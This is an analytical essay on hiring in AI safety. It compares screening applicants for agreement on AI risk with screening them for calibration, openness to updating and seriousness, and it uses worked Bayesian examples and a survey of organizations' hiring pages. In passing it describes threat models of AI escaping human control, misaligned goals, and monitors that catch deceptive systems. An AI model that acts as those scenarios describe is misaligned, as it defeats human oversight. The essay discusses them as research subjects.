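# Screening AI Safety Applicants for How They Reason Rather Than for Agreement About AI Risk

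## Two ways to screen applicants for AI safety work

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. Technical researchers test AI systems for dangerous abilities, look for ways to train systems that do what their developers intend, and build monitors to catch the ones that don't. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international agenda for this technical work, starts with assessing risks, including the risk that people lose control of AI, and then covers designing and verifying trustworthy systems. Other people in the field draft rules for AI developers or advise governments, and others recruit, manage programs and keep organizations running. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an overview of the field's staff shortages, divides the workforce into technical research, policy and governance,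 and generalist work. The employers are nonprofits, university groups, government institutes and teams inside AI companies.

Employers in AI safety have reasons to ask about applicants' views as well as their ability. One reason is that results in this field are hard to check. An organization that works to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe has no simple measure of success, such as sales, and may not learn for years whether a project helped. *Organizational alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the harder a goal is to measure, the more it matters that staff want the same thing as the organization, and that this matters most for the people with the most decision-making power.

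The work also calls for judgment on thin evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting early may bring in useless or harmful measures, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. A researcher choosing next year's project faces a small version of the same problem, which technical skill does not settle.

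### The two screens

A *belief screen* is a hiring criterion based on whether the applicant accepts a particular conclusion about AI risk, such as that advanced AI could cause human extinction, that such AI will probably arrive within ten years, or that no other problem matters as much. A *disposition screen* is a hiring criterion based on how the applicant forms, states and revises beliefs, whatever the conclusions. An interviewer using a belief screen asks how likely a catastrophe is and judges the applicant by the estimate. An interviewer using a disposition screen may ask the same question, but then wants to know how the applicant reached the estimate, how sure they are of it, and what would change it.

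An employer can use a belief screen, a disposition screen, or both. Those who favor belief screens want to work with colleagues without having to reargue the premises every week. Employers who prefer disposition screens are afraid of ending up with a staff that can't see its own mistakes.

"Reasons well" is too vague to hire on, so a disposition screen has to name the dispositions it looks for. The three that matter here are calibration, openness to updating, and a seriousness about safety that is compatible with doubt.

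*Calibration* is the match between a person's stated confidence and how often they are right. About eight in ten of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds at 80% turn out to be true. If only six in ten do, the person is overconfident. A single forecast is little evidence of calibration, since an event that someone put at 10% may happen without proving that person wrong. A person can also be well calibrated without knowing much. In a city where rain falls on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning has excellent calibration, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

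*Openness to updating* is readiness to change a belief by about as much as new evidence warrants. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising beliefs, gives the amount: take the odds one held before, and multiply them by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a test result appears that is five times likelier in a world where AI is on course to escape human control than in a world where it isn't. Someone who began at 30% held odds of 3 to 7, which become 15 to 7, or about 68%. Someone who began at 1% held odds of 1 to 99, which become 5 to 99, or just under 5%. Both have updated correctly, and in percentage points they are now further apart than when they started. So an interviewer cannot read openness off the size of the swing, or off whether the applicant came round in the end. A person who leapt from 1% to 50% on that one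 result would be credulous. (People can also disagree about the factor of five, and a good deal of real disagreement about AI is of that kind.)

*Seriousness about safety* means being willing to treat possible severe harm from AI as a reason for work and caution, even when one thinks it unlikely. A 1% chance of losing eight billion lives is, on average, a loss of eighty million, and people insure their houses against fires they don't expect to have. But someone who puts the chance at one in a trillion has little reason to spend a career on it, and there is no agreed threshold between that and 1%.

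### Threat models, and what people doubt when they doubt

Skeptics in the field usually doubt a particular *threat model*, meaning a specific account of how AI could cause severe harm, and few doubt AI risk altogether. *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, divides a threat model into a development model, which describes how people come to build a very powerful AI system, and a risk model, which describes how that system leads to catastrophe. An applicant can accept either half and reject the other. For example, they may agree that such a system would be dangerous but think that today's training methods will never produce one.

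Two threat models show how different these accounts can be. In the first, people cause the harm. A malicious group develops a biological weapon with help from an AI system that has expert knowledge of biology, then releases it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes a chain from a hazard (a model with the relevant capabilities) to an event (the release) to a consequence (mass injury and death). A skeptic may argue that the weakest link is getting the materials, which a chatbot cannot supply. Bengio and colleagues treat the strength of that barrier as an open question.

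The other threat model is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This can happen without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: the systems have capabilities that could undermine human control, they have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to cause harm. The propensity could come from *misalignment*, where training leaves a system with goals that conflict with what its developers wanted. Skeptics argue that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely. Some call such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to merit attention given how severe they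 could be.

A person can doubt one threat model and still worry about another. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, took this position in an interview with McLean (2024) for *Big Picture AI Safety*. He argued that language models had turned out to be good at understanding what users mean, which undercut the old picture of AI as a literal-minded genie that grants wishes in ruinous ways. He still thought an AI takeover was possible, but expected that if one happened, it would be because a human had asked for it. Whether he passed a belief screen would depend on whether the employer asked about takeover in general or only about misaligned takeover.

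The boundary between these accounts is disputed. Richard Ngo argues in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that the line between misuse and misalignment is not very useful, because misusing an AI agent will mostly mean telling it to do something on its own. After that first instruction, the two cases look much alike.

### Four applicants

Suppose an employer is hiring a researcher, and its belief screen requires applicants to agree that there is at least a one-in-ten chance that AI escapes human control, with catastrophic results, by 2050. Four people with the same technical skill apply.

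Ruth puts the chance at 30%. She has read the main arguments and the best replies to them, she can name the step she trusts least, and she can describe findings that would lower her estimate to 10%.

Owen also says 30%, which is the estimate of a researcher he admires. When asked what would change his mind, he says he would wait to see what the researcher wrote.

Farida says 1%. She has read what Ruth has read and thinks that monitoring would expose a dangerous system long before it could do much harm. She can say which experimental results would raise her estimate. She thinks that even 1% is far too high for comfort, and she wants to build the tests that could prove her wrong.

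Colin calls the whole subject science fiction. He has read none of it and does not plan to.

| Applicant | Position | Belief screen | Disposition screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Accepts the claim after careful thought | Passes | Passes |
| Owen | Accepts it by deference | Passes | Fails |
| Farida | Doubts it after careful thought | Fails | Passes |
| Colin | Dismisses it unread | Fails | Fails |

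Ruth passes both screens and Colin fails both, so the choice of screen affects only Owen and Farida. An employer who applies both screens would keep only Ruth.

Owen's deference deserves more consideration than the table gives it. Everyone defers on most things, and nobody works out the future of AI from scratch. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how its writer half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around that person's estimate of when powerful AI will arrive. The writer came to reject such *blind* deference, partly because it leaves a person unable to update, but kept a place for *mindful* deference, which takes real thought about the underlying questions. Even choosing whom to trust involves judgment. For example, a person might follow forecasters with good track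 records because they seem well calibrated, or the heads of AI companies because they may have inside information. If Owen could explain a choice like that and say what would make him abandon it, he would have a decent claim to pass the disposition screen, but as described, he can't. Colin may be deferring too, to people who laugh at the subject.

Farida's failure on the belief screen also depends on which claim the employer picked and what evidence has come in so far. She would have passed if the employer had picked the claim "loss of control is likely enough to deserve serious work". She would also pass the original version, with no change in how she reasons, if two independent results came in, each of the fivefold strength described above. Her odds would then rise from 1:99 to 25:99, or about 20%.

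A fifth applicant might read everything Farida has read, reach 1% by the same reasoning, and be unconcerned about the risk. This person may be well calibrated and open to evidence, and lacks only seriousness. An employer who wants to screen for seriousness therefore has to assess it separately from the applicant's estimate. Treating a low estimate as proof that an applicant isn't serious would be screening for belief again.

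### What "mission alignment" runs together

Job advertisements and hiring managers seldom speak of belief screens. They more often say "mission alignment". In *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, an article by the AI safety course provider BlueDot, this includes having engaged with AI risk seriously enough to explain why the work matters, ideally having made career choices that reflect this, and having motives beyond pay. The term conflates factual beliefs, values, and commitments about conduct.

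Factual beliefs are claims about the world, such as Ruth's 30%, and evidence can show them to be wrong. Values are what a person cares about and how much. People can easily share values while disagreeing about facts, though the vocabulary tends to obscure this. ConcernedEAs is an anonymous group of critics within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. In *What actually is "value-alignment"?*, the group argues that effective altruists who call someone "value-aligned" usually mean that the person holds a whole set of philosophical, political and methodological views. A commenter replied that this misuses the term, and defined a value-aligned person as someone who puts some weight on benefits to others and thinks that helping more is better than helping less. By that standard, even a socialist who sabotages shipments of foreign aid could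 qualify, if they sincerely believe that sabotage helps most and would stop if they learned it didn't.

An employee may promise to keep dangerous findings confidential, to report safety problems even when the report is unwelcome, or to carry out a decision after arguing against it and losing. These commitments about conduct do not require agreement about probabilities. A fire warden clears the building at every alarm, even when he expects a false alarm, and Farida could likewise run a project on the working assumption that an AI system may be deceiving its testers. Holding the approved belief does not guarantee good conduct either, since Owen could hold it and still leak the results.

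A belief screen assesses only factual beliefs. A disposition screen mainly assesses how applicants handle factual beliefs, though it also covers part of their values by assessing how seriously they take safety. An employer learns little about conduct from either screen and needs separate questions and references to assess it.

An employer needs a way to measure whichever of these qualities it wants, and psychologists judge a measure by its reliability and validity. *Reliability* is the degree to which a measure gives the same person similar scores across occasions, questions or raters. *Validity* is the degree to which it captures what it claims to capture, or predicts the outcome for which people use it. A measure can be reliable without being valid. If an employer asks Ruth and Owen on ten different days how likely a catastrophe is, each will answer 30% every time. The question is still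 not a valid measure of how they reason, because they give the same answer even though only one of them has thought about it.

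## Arguments for hiring on beliefs and for hiring on reasoning

An employer that hires Owen and turns Farida away is betting that his conclusion will be more useful at work than the way she reached hers. There are decent reasons to make that bet, but several of them are reasons to hire people who understand the employer's premises or share its aims, and Farida does both.

### Shared premises save time

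Colleagues who agree on the basics don't have to argue about whether a project is worth doing. In *Culture Clash* (2010), the economist Eric Van den Steen used a simple model to study how shared beliefs affect a firm. A manager can delegate more and monitor less when she expects an employee to make the choices she would make. The model also predicts harder work, faster coordination, more communication and less internal lobbying. The drawback is that people who already agree experiment less and collect less information.

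*Field-Building and Deep Models* is a 2018 dialogue between two invented characters about hiring for AI safety. One of them, Ben, says that a group working on something new builds up a long chain of reasoning that outsiders haven't followed. The founders base thousands of decisions on that chain, so he thinks a co-founder has to share at least 90% of it. He would extend this to support staff, because an operations manager, for example, needs to know what a workshop is for before choosing between better food and cheaper travel. The other character, Albert, doubts that an office manager needs any particular feelings about the fate of humanity.

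Ben's examples support requiring understanding, which is less demanding than requiring agreement. The operations manager can know exactly what the workshop is for and still think the danger is remote. Ben nearly concedes this when he reports that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, especially want colleagues who have absorbed their models and still disagree. Farida fits this description. Colin would exhaust his colleagues, but a disposition screen already excludes him.

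Ruth's and Farida's estimates of the danger still differ by a factor of thirty, so they will sometimes rank projects differently, and someone will have to decide between them. A rule such as "argue, then the manager chooses" settles these disagreements, but it reduces the delegation that makes shared beliefs attractive.

Employers may also overrate the benefit of shared beliefs. Van den Steen, in *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*, argues that people like to work with those who share their beliefs because they expect such colleagues to do the right thing. He shows that, from an outsider's perspective, firms on average invest too much in shared beliefs. The result is theoretical but plausible, since a manager who is sure of a belief will expect like-minded applicants to be right, while an outsider will expect only that they will agree with the manager. Van den Steen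 adds that beliefs inside an organization converge over time anyway, through shared learning. If an employer hires only a few doubters, they may therefore come to share their colleagues' beliefs after some years.

### Belief and motivation

Many AI safety organizations have fewer than fifty staff and, as BlueDot found, can't match the salaries of large technology companies. They need people who will work hard for reasons other than pay, and believing that the work may prevent a catastrophe is a powerful motive.

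Experiments show that people work harder for a mission they like. Carpenter and Gong (2016), in *Motivating Agents*, identified workers' preferred missions, then randomly assigned them to organizations that matched or conflicted with those preferences. According to a summary from IZA, a labor economics institute, people assigned to work for the political candidate they opposed did 43% less. Performance pay greatly narrowed the gap, mostly by raising effort among the mismatched workers. But performance pay requires output that an employer can count, and AI safety organizations can seldom count theirs.

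But Farida doubts a forecast without opposing her employer's mission. She is more like a campaign worker who wants her candidate to win but expects him to lose, and the experiment did not test anyone like that. Other studies also measure something other than factual belief. *The Persistence of Prosocial Work Effort as a Function of Mission Match* put people under unreasonable performance demands and found that identifying with the particular organization's mission increased persistence more than a self-reported readiness for sacrifice did. *Do agents care for the mission of their job?*, a field experiment, found that a socially useful mission by itself improved the performance of only a small group of workers, while those who had chosen the mission-oriented job performed markedly better. An applicant who gives up a better-paid job to work on AI safety has made that kind of choice, whatever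 probability they put on disaster.

Applicants' beliefs might still affect how long they stay. If two years of reassuring results lowered Farida's estimate of the risk from 1% to 0.01%, she might leave, and her employer would lose a trained researcher. Ruth starts with a higher estimate, so the same results might not persuade her to leave. Owen might stay whatever the results were, but that isn't a good reason to hire him.

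### Goals that are hard to measure

The argument for hiring people who share an AI safety organization's goal is that they will make good choices when nobody is checking. The organization can't pay staff by how much they lower the chance of a catastrophe, the way a shoe shop can pay by the pair sold without caring what its staff think of shoes. It sees papers, reports, citations and invitations to speak, and a clever employee can get all of these without making anyone safer. For example, a researcher with a month to build a test might have to choose between one that will impress reviewers and a duller one that would reveal more about a dangerous ability, and the manager may never find out that there was a choice. Senior staff make the most such choices, and their mistakes do more harm.

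People who disagree about probabilities can still want the same outcome, and Farida would build the dull test. But her estimates also guide the choices that nobody checks. If she thinks engineered pandemics are a far likelier danger than loss of control, she will spend her spare afternoons on pandemics, with the best intentions. An employer that wants her to spend them on loss of control has to say so.

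This argument has a bigger problem as support for belief screens. A shoe shop can tell from poor sales that its plan is bad, but if an organization's results can't show that its strategy is wrong, it has to rely on people who are willing to think so. The lack of feedback that makes shared goals valuable therefore also makes disagreement about facts valuable, and an employer who accepts the argument has reason to screen hard for values and lightly for conclusions.

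### What employees take with them

People who leave a job keep the skills, contacts, inside knowledge and reputation it gave them. An employer that considers only who will do the best work this year therefore ignores many of the effects of hiring. Some people in AI safety drew this lesson when three employees left the forecasting organization Epoch AI to found a startup that aims to automate human work. If a safety organization trains someone who then uses that training to speed up AI development, the organization may have done more harm than good by its own standards, and its funders may conclude that it has. People may also stop talking frankly to its staff.

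The argument also assumes that people's beliefs when they are hired predict what they will do after they leave. They probably do to some extent, since a person who thinks AI is safe has less reason to hold back from building it. But the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic cited the dangers of AI as a reason to start their companies, so people who worry about the risk can still accelerate the technology. Honesty, diligence and a sense of responsibility may predict conduct better, and many people would rather give influence to a scrupulous person who disagrees with them than to a careless one who agrees.

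An employer can also ask applicants directly to commit to keeping confidences, disclosing conflicts of interest, and perhaps not starting a certain sort of company for a time. Such commitments are hard to write and even harder to enforce, and in many places the law restricts agreements not to compete. A strict commitment also puts off the people it was meant to accommodate, because someone who thinks automating work is good for the world won't promise not to do it. A general rule that former staff may not use what they learned against their old employer's interests would also apply to people who leave AI companies to warn the public about them. A duty to keep specific information confidential avoids most of these problems, though it would not stop anyone from founding a startup.

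### Doubt as a sign of poor reasoning

One argument for hiring on beliefs is that some claims are so well supported that rejecting them is evidence of how well a person reasons. An employer wouldn't hire a navigator who thought the Earth was flat, for example. People who believe in AI risk may think the case for it is now strong enough to treat applicants who reject it the same way.

How much an employer can learn from an applicant rejecting a claim depends on how sure the employer can be of the claim and how reliably careful people judge claims of that sort. Suppose careful people accept a certain claim 70% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false, while careless people accept it half the time either way. An employer who is 90% sure of the claim should expect a careful applicant to reject it with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 34%, and a careless one with probability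 50%. A rejection then multiplies the odds that the applicant is careful by 34/50, or 0.68, so someone who looked equally likely to be careful or careless now has about a 40% chance of being careful. That is some evidence, but ten minutes of asking for reasons would probably provide more. An employer who is only 50% sure of the claim learns nothing from a rejection, since they should expect either kind of applicant to reject it with probability 50%.

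The navigator case is different because careful people almost all agree that the Earth isn't flat, but they don't agree about AI risk. McLean interviewed AI safety experts, found more opposition to standard views than expected, and concluded that the field is more divided on important questions than outsiders might think. Accurate forecasters also disagree about AI risk.

Doubt can also come from a different standard of evidence. A contributor to the discussion of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that many machine learning researchers don't accept strong conclusions from abstract arguments until they see more directly relevant data. This standard may be too strict for dangers that could arrive before the data do, but someone who applies it consistently is still reasoning. An interviewer can check whether an applicant applies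 it consistently by asking what data would be enough to convince them.

### Why the agreement of selected staff proves nothing

People treat agreement among thoughtful colleagues as evidence, and with reason. Take the same careful people, who accept a claim 70% of the time if it is true and 30% if it is false, and suppose for now that they make up their minds independently. An employer hires ten of them without asking about the claim and later learns that seven accept it. Each acceptance is 7/3 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and each rejection is 3/7 times as likely. Multiplying these together gives

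(7/3)⁷ × (3/7)³ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30.

The seven acceptances and three rejections favor the claim by about 30 to 1.

If the employer instead hires only people who accept the claim, all ten of its staff will accept it whether or not it is true. Their agreement has a probability of 1 either way, so it is no evidence for the claim. People may forget how the ten were selected and treat them as an unselected group. They would then compute (7/3)¹⁰ and conclude that the evidence favors the claim by nearly 4,800 to 1.

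A defender of belief screens can answer that the employer can also learn from the applicants it rejects. If it interviewed fifteen careful applicants to fill its ten places, then ten accepted the claim and five rejected it, which favors the claim by (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If it had to interview thirty, the ten acceptances and twenty rejections count against the claim by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. The employer can also read its critics or hire outsiders to review its work. But none of this helps unless somebody keeps count. Doubters who have heard about the screen may not apply, or may say what the employer wants to hear. Rejected applicants also won't be there to question a project that depends on the disputed claim.

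The calculation applies only to agreement. An experiment or a sound argument is just as good when it comes from a screened employee as when it comes from anyone else. A change of mind after hiring is also informative. If three of the ten believers come to doubt the claim while working on it, the employer should want to know why.

A disposition screen doesn't completely solve the problem, because applicants select themselves. Suppose careful people who reject the claim are a third as likely to apply as careful people who accept it. Then about 88% of careful applicants accept the claim if it is true, and 56% do if it is false. Seven acceptances among ten hires are then weak evidence against the claim, by about 2 to 1, because more would be expected if it were true. Without this difference in who applies, the same seven acceptances would strongly support the claim. An employer that wants to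 learn from its staff's opinions therefore has to seek out doubters as well as admit those who apply.

Independence matters as well. If all ten staff took their view from one teacher, their ten acceptances are worth one, or 7 to 3.

### Errors that nobody is placed to notice

Carla Zoe Cremer's *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists* (2020) describes how this kind of selection may affect a whole movement. Surveys between 2014 and 2019 found that 64% to 81% of effective altruists favored consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, compared with 23% of professional philosophers. Effective altruists may be right and the philosophers behind, or recruitment, a shared reading list or groupthink may have produced the agreement. The survey figures aren't enough to tell which, for the reason shown in the calculation.

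Cremer's main worry is that like-minded groups will fail to correct their mistakes. Improving the long-run future is so uncertain that mistakes are inevitable, and success depends on noticing them. Members can't examine what Cremer calls "mute" assumptions, because they don't recognize them as assumptions and see no alternatives. Someone outside may point one out, but the group won't spend time on the criticism unless a member finds it plausible, which happens less often the more alike the members are. Members still welcome small disagreements, which even make them more confident that the group can do its thinking without outside help, but they tend to take a deep disagreement as a sign that the speaker doesn't understand. Leaders also fund and hire people who think as they do, and those who feel out of place leave or never join.

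Cremer grants that agreement is efficient, and that a group that had to keep debating the scientific method would get little done. But Cremer argues that effective altruists confuse reaching the next goal efficiently with making progress toward the final one. Cremer also admits that this account rests on personal experience from 2015 to 2020, and that there is little data on how much effective altruists' thinking differs. Cremer calls for research into how much agreement is useful, assuming that a group can have too little as well as too much.

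One commenter under the post saw the long-term part of the movement as an interest group for the future, which can be uniform and efficient because it doesn't decide what humanity will do. Another thought a community should begin with strong agreement and loosen up later, since a group that starts out vague may never attract talent or converge on anything. A third compared the situation to a startup, which is more likely to fail from being slow than from being wrong. If a catastrophe may be close, people might accept being wrong about a great deal as long as they prevent it in time.

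The startup comparison is a flawed defense of belief screens because it assumes that catastrophe may be close, which is one of the claims under dispute. An employer that relies on it is using a belief to justify not testing that belief. The interest-group reply is stronger, but it works only for organizations that are interest groups, not for those whose job is to advise governments on how large a risk is.

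A commenter on *Field-Building and Deep Models* proposed little variation within organizations, so that each explores its idea in depth, and plenty of variation between them, so that the field doesn't rely on one idea. That would address much of Cremer's worry if the organizations were independent. Cremer's description suggests that many aren't, because people move between the central institutions, sometimes from a funder to an organization it funds.

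Threat models also change, so a screen for a narrow belief can become outdated. An employer that in 2015 hired only people who expected AI to follow instructions too literally, with disastrous results, would have had to reconsider when language models turned out to be good at understanding what users meant. Ruth could reconsider because she would know which step of the argument had failed, while Owen would wait to hear from the researcher he admires. Defenders of belief screens can reduce the problem by choosing a broad claim, such as "advanced AI could cause a catastrophe", which can still be true if any one threat model fails. But a broader claim lets more doubters pass, and at some point the screen stops doing what its supporters wanted.

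### Taking a 1% risk seriously

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that someone who puts the chance at 1%, as Farida does, can still have good reason to work on the problem. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies use when they write safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP, about $85,000. If the danger would strike once in the next ten or twenty years, spending 5% to 10% of income each year could be reasonable, before accounting for how effective the spending is.

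Jones then builds in that allowance. His baseline case has a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade or so. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With no value placed on future generations, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%. These startling numbers depend on guesses about how effective the spending would be. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones ran ten million simulations with varied assumptions. The average answer was slightly more than 8% of GDP, but in about a third of the cases the right amount was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending wouldn't work.

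The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to an applicant choosing a career. Suppose a career in AI safety removes one millionth of whatever risk there is, and that the catastrophe would kill eight billion people. By Farida's estimate, the career saves 0.01 × 0.000001 × 8 billion lives, or 80 on average. By Ruth's, it saves 2,400. Saving 80 lives is a good career by most standards. But if either of them could expect to save 200 people by working on malaria, then by their own estimates Farida should do that instead and Ruth should stay in AI safety. In terms of expected value, a doubter can have good reason to do this work, but whether a given doubter does depends on their alternatives as well as their estimate, and an interviewer can ask about both.

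### Does seriousness bring back a minimum belief?

A critic of disposition screens might say that they include a hidden belief screen. Nobody works to prevent a harm they think impossible, so an applicant who puts the risk at one in a trillion would fail on seriousness because of that estimate. On this view, the employer has set a minimum estimate without saying what it is.

The objection is correct up to a point, and Jones's model can be used to estimate where the minimum might lie. With his baseline figures, optimal spending falls to zero when the risk is about 0.24%. But that threshold depends on other facts, and it would drop to about 0.07% if a year's GDP could remove 90% of the removable risk instead of half. So there is no single probability below which a person stops being serious. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and thinks the problem is tractable may have more reason to work on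 it than someone who puts it at 2% and thinks the problem is hopeless.

An employer could try to test applicants' values without requiring a minimum belief in AI risk by asking what they would do if they came to believe the risk was 1%. But this would let in someone who puts the risk at one in a trillion, who might give an excellent answer and have no present reason to care about the job. That may not matter for a short contract, but it does for a post with a lot of discretion, where the employer should state a minimum openly and keep it low.

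A low minimum, such as 0.1%, does much less damage than the one-in-ten screen that Farida failed. If staff all had to put the risk above 0.1% to be hired, their agreement on that point isn't evidence for it. But they can still disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 30%, and how they divide on that remains informative. The minimum also excludes few people who would have passed a calibration test. Someone who puts the risk from a technology that doesn't exist yet at one in a trillion is claiming a precision that nobody has shown on such questions. The hard cases are people who put it at, say, one in five thousand, because they may be sensible and the employer will still turn them away for what they believe.

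### How the balance shifts with the role

*Forecasting* is the clearest case for screening on disposition. A forecasting group sells beliefs, and if it hires people for believing that powerful AI is five years away, it will spend money to report that same belief. But forecasters also learn a lot about where AI is heading, partly because people talk to them freely, so the concern about what employees take with them when they leave is strongest here. Commitments about confidentiality and conflicts of interest address that concern more directly than a question about timelines would.

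In *engineering*, managers can often check the work, for example by seeing whether the code runs, so the argument from hard-to-measure goals is weaker. An engineer who builds a monitor to catch deceptive AI has to understand how a system might deceive and be willing to work as though it will. Believing that it will adds little. Belief matters even less in support roles. *Hiring non-EA Talent* (Nesic Skuratova, 2024) describes how the effective altruism group in Serbia hired two part-time staff from outside the movement, for marketing and for outreach, and had them take its introductory course in their first month. Nesic Skuratova reports that their professional experience made a huge difference to the group's outreach. She recommends that employers ask how much familiarity with the movement each role needs. A translator has to understand the concepts, but the person who sets up the payroll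 probably doesn't. The argument for shared goals does apply to engineers who choose which tests to build, because their work is closer to research than to support.

*Grantmaking* gives an employer reasons to hire on beliefs and reasons to hire on reasoning. Grantmakers have wide discretion, and years may pass before anyone can tell whether a grant did any good, so an employer needs people who share its goals and take the risk seriously. But grantmakers also choose among experts who contradict one another, and a mistake in their understanding of the field affects everyone they fund. If all of a funder's staff hold the same threat model, researchers with a different one will have trouble getting money, and the funder may later mistake the resulting agreement among its grantees for evidence that the model is right. A funder therefore has more reason than most employers to want both Ruth and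 Farida, and to let either of them back a project that the other would turn down.

Belief screens are easiest to defend for advocacy jobs, because a campaigner who doubts the cause must either mislead the public or keep departing from the campaign's message. The employer should still be careful about which belief it screens for. For example, a ban on advanced AI might remove the risk entirely but lead to 200 million deaths by delaying medical progress. Ruth, who expects 2.4 billion deaths on average without the ban, would campaign for it. Farida, who expects 80 million, would oppose it, but she could sincerely argue for a law requiring companies to test their systems for dangerous abilities. An organization that campaigns for the ban has good reason to ask its spokespeople whether they believe in it, but much less reason to ask the researcher who checks its figures.

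## What AI safety organizations say they look for

None of the eleven organizations compared here publishes a requirement that specifies a probability and a date, like the one Farida failed. Their recruitment pages from 2025 and 2026 use vaguer phrases, such as "mission alignment" and "care deeply", and it takes some interpretation to tell whether an organization means a belief, a motive or a way of thinking.

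Almost all the organizations want people who care about AI safety. This is close to seriousness, but it is too common a requirement to distinguish them, so the comparison uses narrower tests. An organization counts as asking for a conclusion if applicants must accept a particular claim about AI or care about a particular danger, such as human extinction. It counts as asking for a disposition if applicants need something close to calibration or openness to updating, such as saying how uncertain they are or looking for other explanations of a result. Several organizations could reasonably be grouped differently.

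### Organizations that name a conclusion

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team comes closest to openly requiring a belief. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The team says its staff are "bought into" the view that AGI could arrive before long and would bring unprecedented dangers, perhaps great enough to threaten humanity's survival, and that they accept a duty to act on this. It adds that its members disagree significantly about the details and the best plan.

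These claims are weaker than they sound. Farida could agree that AGI might come soon, and she thinks a 1% chance of losing control of it is far too high. Taken literally, the criterion excludes only Colin of the four applicants, so it works like requiring a low minimum estimate of the risk. But an interviewer might expect more worry than the wording requires, and Farida would have no way of knowing.

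The team also tells applicants that it would rather produce evidence than advocate. It thinks many arguments about AI safety come down to factual disagreements, such as whether AI could rapidly improve itself through software alone, and it wants to help resolve them. When it studied training models on their own written reasoning, it looked for the conditions that make this risky instead of building demonstrations of it going wrong. The team published this preference, which is arguably a disposition, mainly to attract people who share it. It also wants people who are comfortable with uncertainty, by which it seems to mean people who can make good decisions despite it, though an overconfident person might also claim to do that.

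OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* job includes building worst-case demonstrations of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human well-being, then turning them into repeatable tests. The ideal applicant already thinks about these problems "night and day", shares the mission of building safe AGI that benefits everyone, and agrees with the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles. These criteria could exclude someone for worrying too much about AI risk, although people usually object to belief screens for excluding applicants who worry too little. A researcher who expects AGI to end in catastrophe and thinks nobody should build it yet may think about the problem night and day without sharing the mission.

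Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* sets out principles for the company's staff. One of them, "Hold light and shade", includes the claims that AI could pose unprecedented risks to humanity and bring unprecedented benefits. Someone who accepted only one of these claims would be an odd fit. But Anthropic presents the principles as a guide to how colleagues behave, and doesn't ask applicants to endorse each one. For non-technical jobs, it looks for clarity, judgment and a genuine interest in the mission.

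The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says in *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* that strong applicants "care deeply about existential risk". MIRI also uses the eight-week fellowship, which it scheduled for 2026, to find full-time staff. Someone can care about extinction while giving it any probability above the low minimum needed to take it seriously.

MIRI's communications team has a more obvious reason to want people who share its views. *MIRI Comms is hiring* says the team's aim for 2026 is to get "the MIRI worldview" in front of as many people as possible, and screening for beliefs is easiest to defend for that kind of advocacy. MIRI planned to advertise more widely later but was especially keen to hear first from people in its existing network. That would tend to produce like-minded applicants even if nobody asked about their beliefs.

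MATS is a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with AI safety mentors, and it accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants. It looks for "clear mission alignment", meaning a genuine commitment to making AI safe and not just to a career in AI. Applicants should also already know the field's models of risk. Farida could meet these criteria, but applicants for summer 2026 also had to rank AI risks. MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how well it matched a reference ordering, according to its *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* If that ordering puts loss of control above engineered pandemics, Farida would lose points for a considered disagreement, while Owen could score well by copying the researcher he admires.

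### Organizations that name dispositions

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, expects every hire to demonstrate four values, including calibration and openness. Its *Operating Values* explains that calibration includes giving a full and honest picture of what one believes, how confidently, for what reasons, and why someone might reasonably disagree. Staff use numerical probabilities and examine how experts reached their conclusions instead of accepting them blindly. They may still defer, especially to someone in a position to see something they can't. Owen's deference wouldn't meet this standard, because he hasn't asked whether the researcher he follows is in that position.

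At Coefficient Giving, openness means seeking feedback and new information, and considering that the organization's basic assumptions about philanthropy, philosophy or how the world works may be mistaken. The organization also expects staff who can't resolve a disagreement to "disagree and commit", which means stating their concerns and then putting their full effort behind the decision. Under this rule, Ruth and Farida could work on the same team without first agreeing on a probability.

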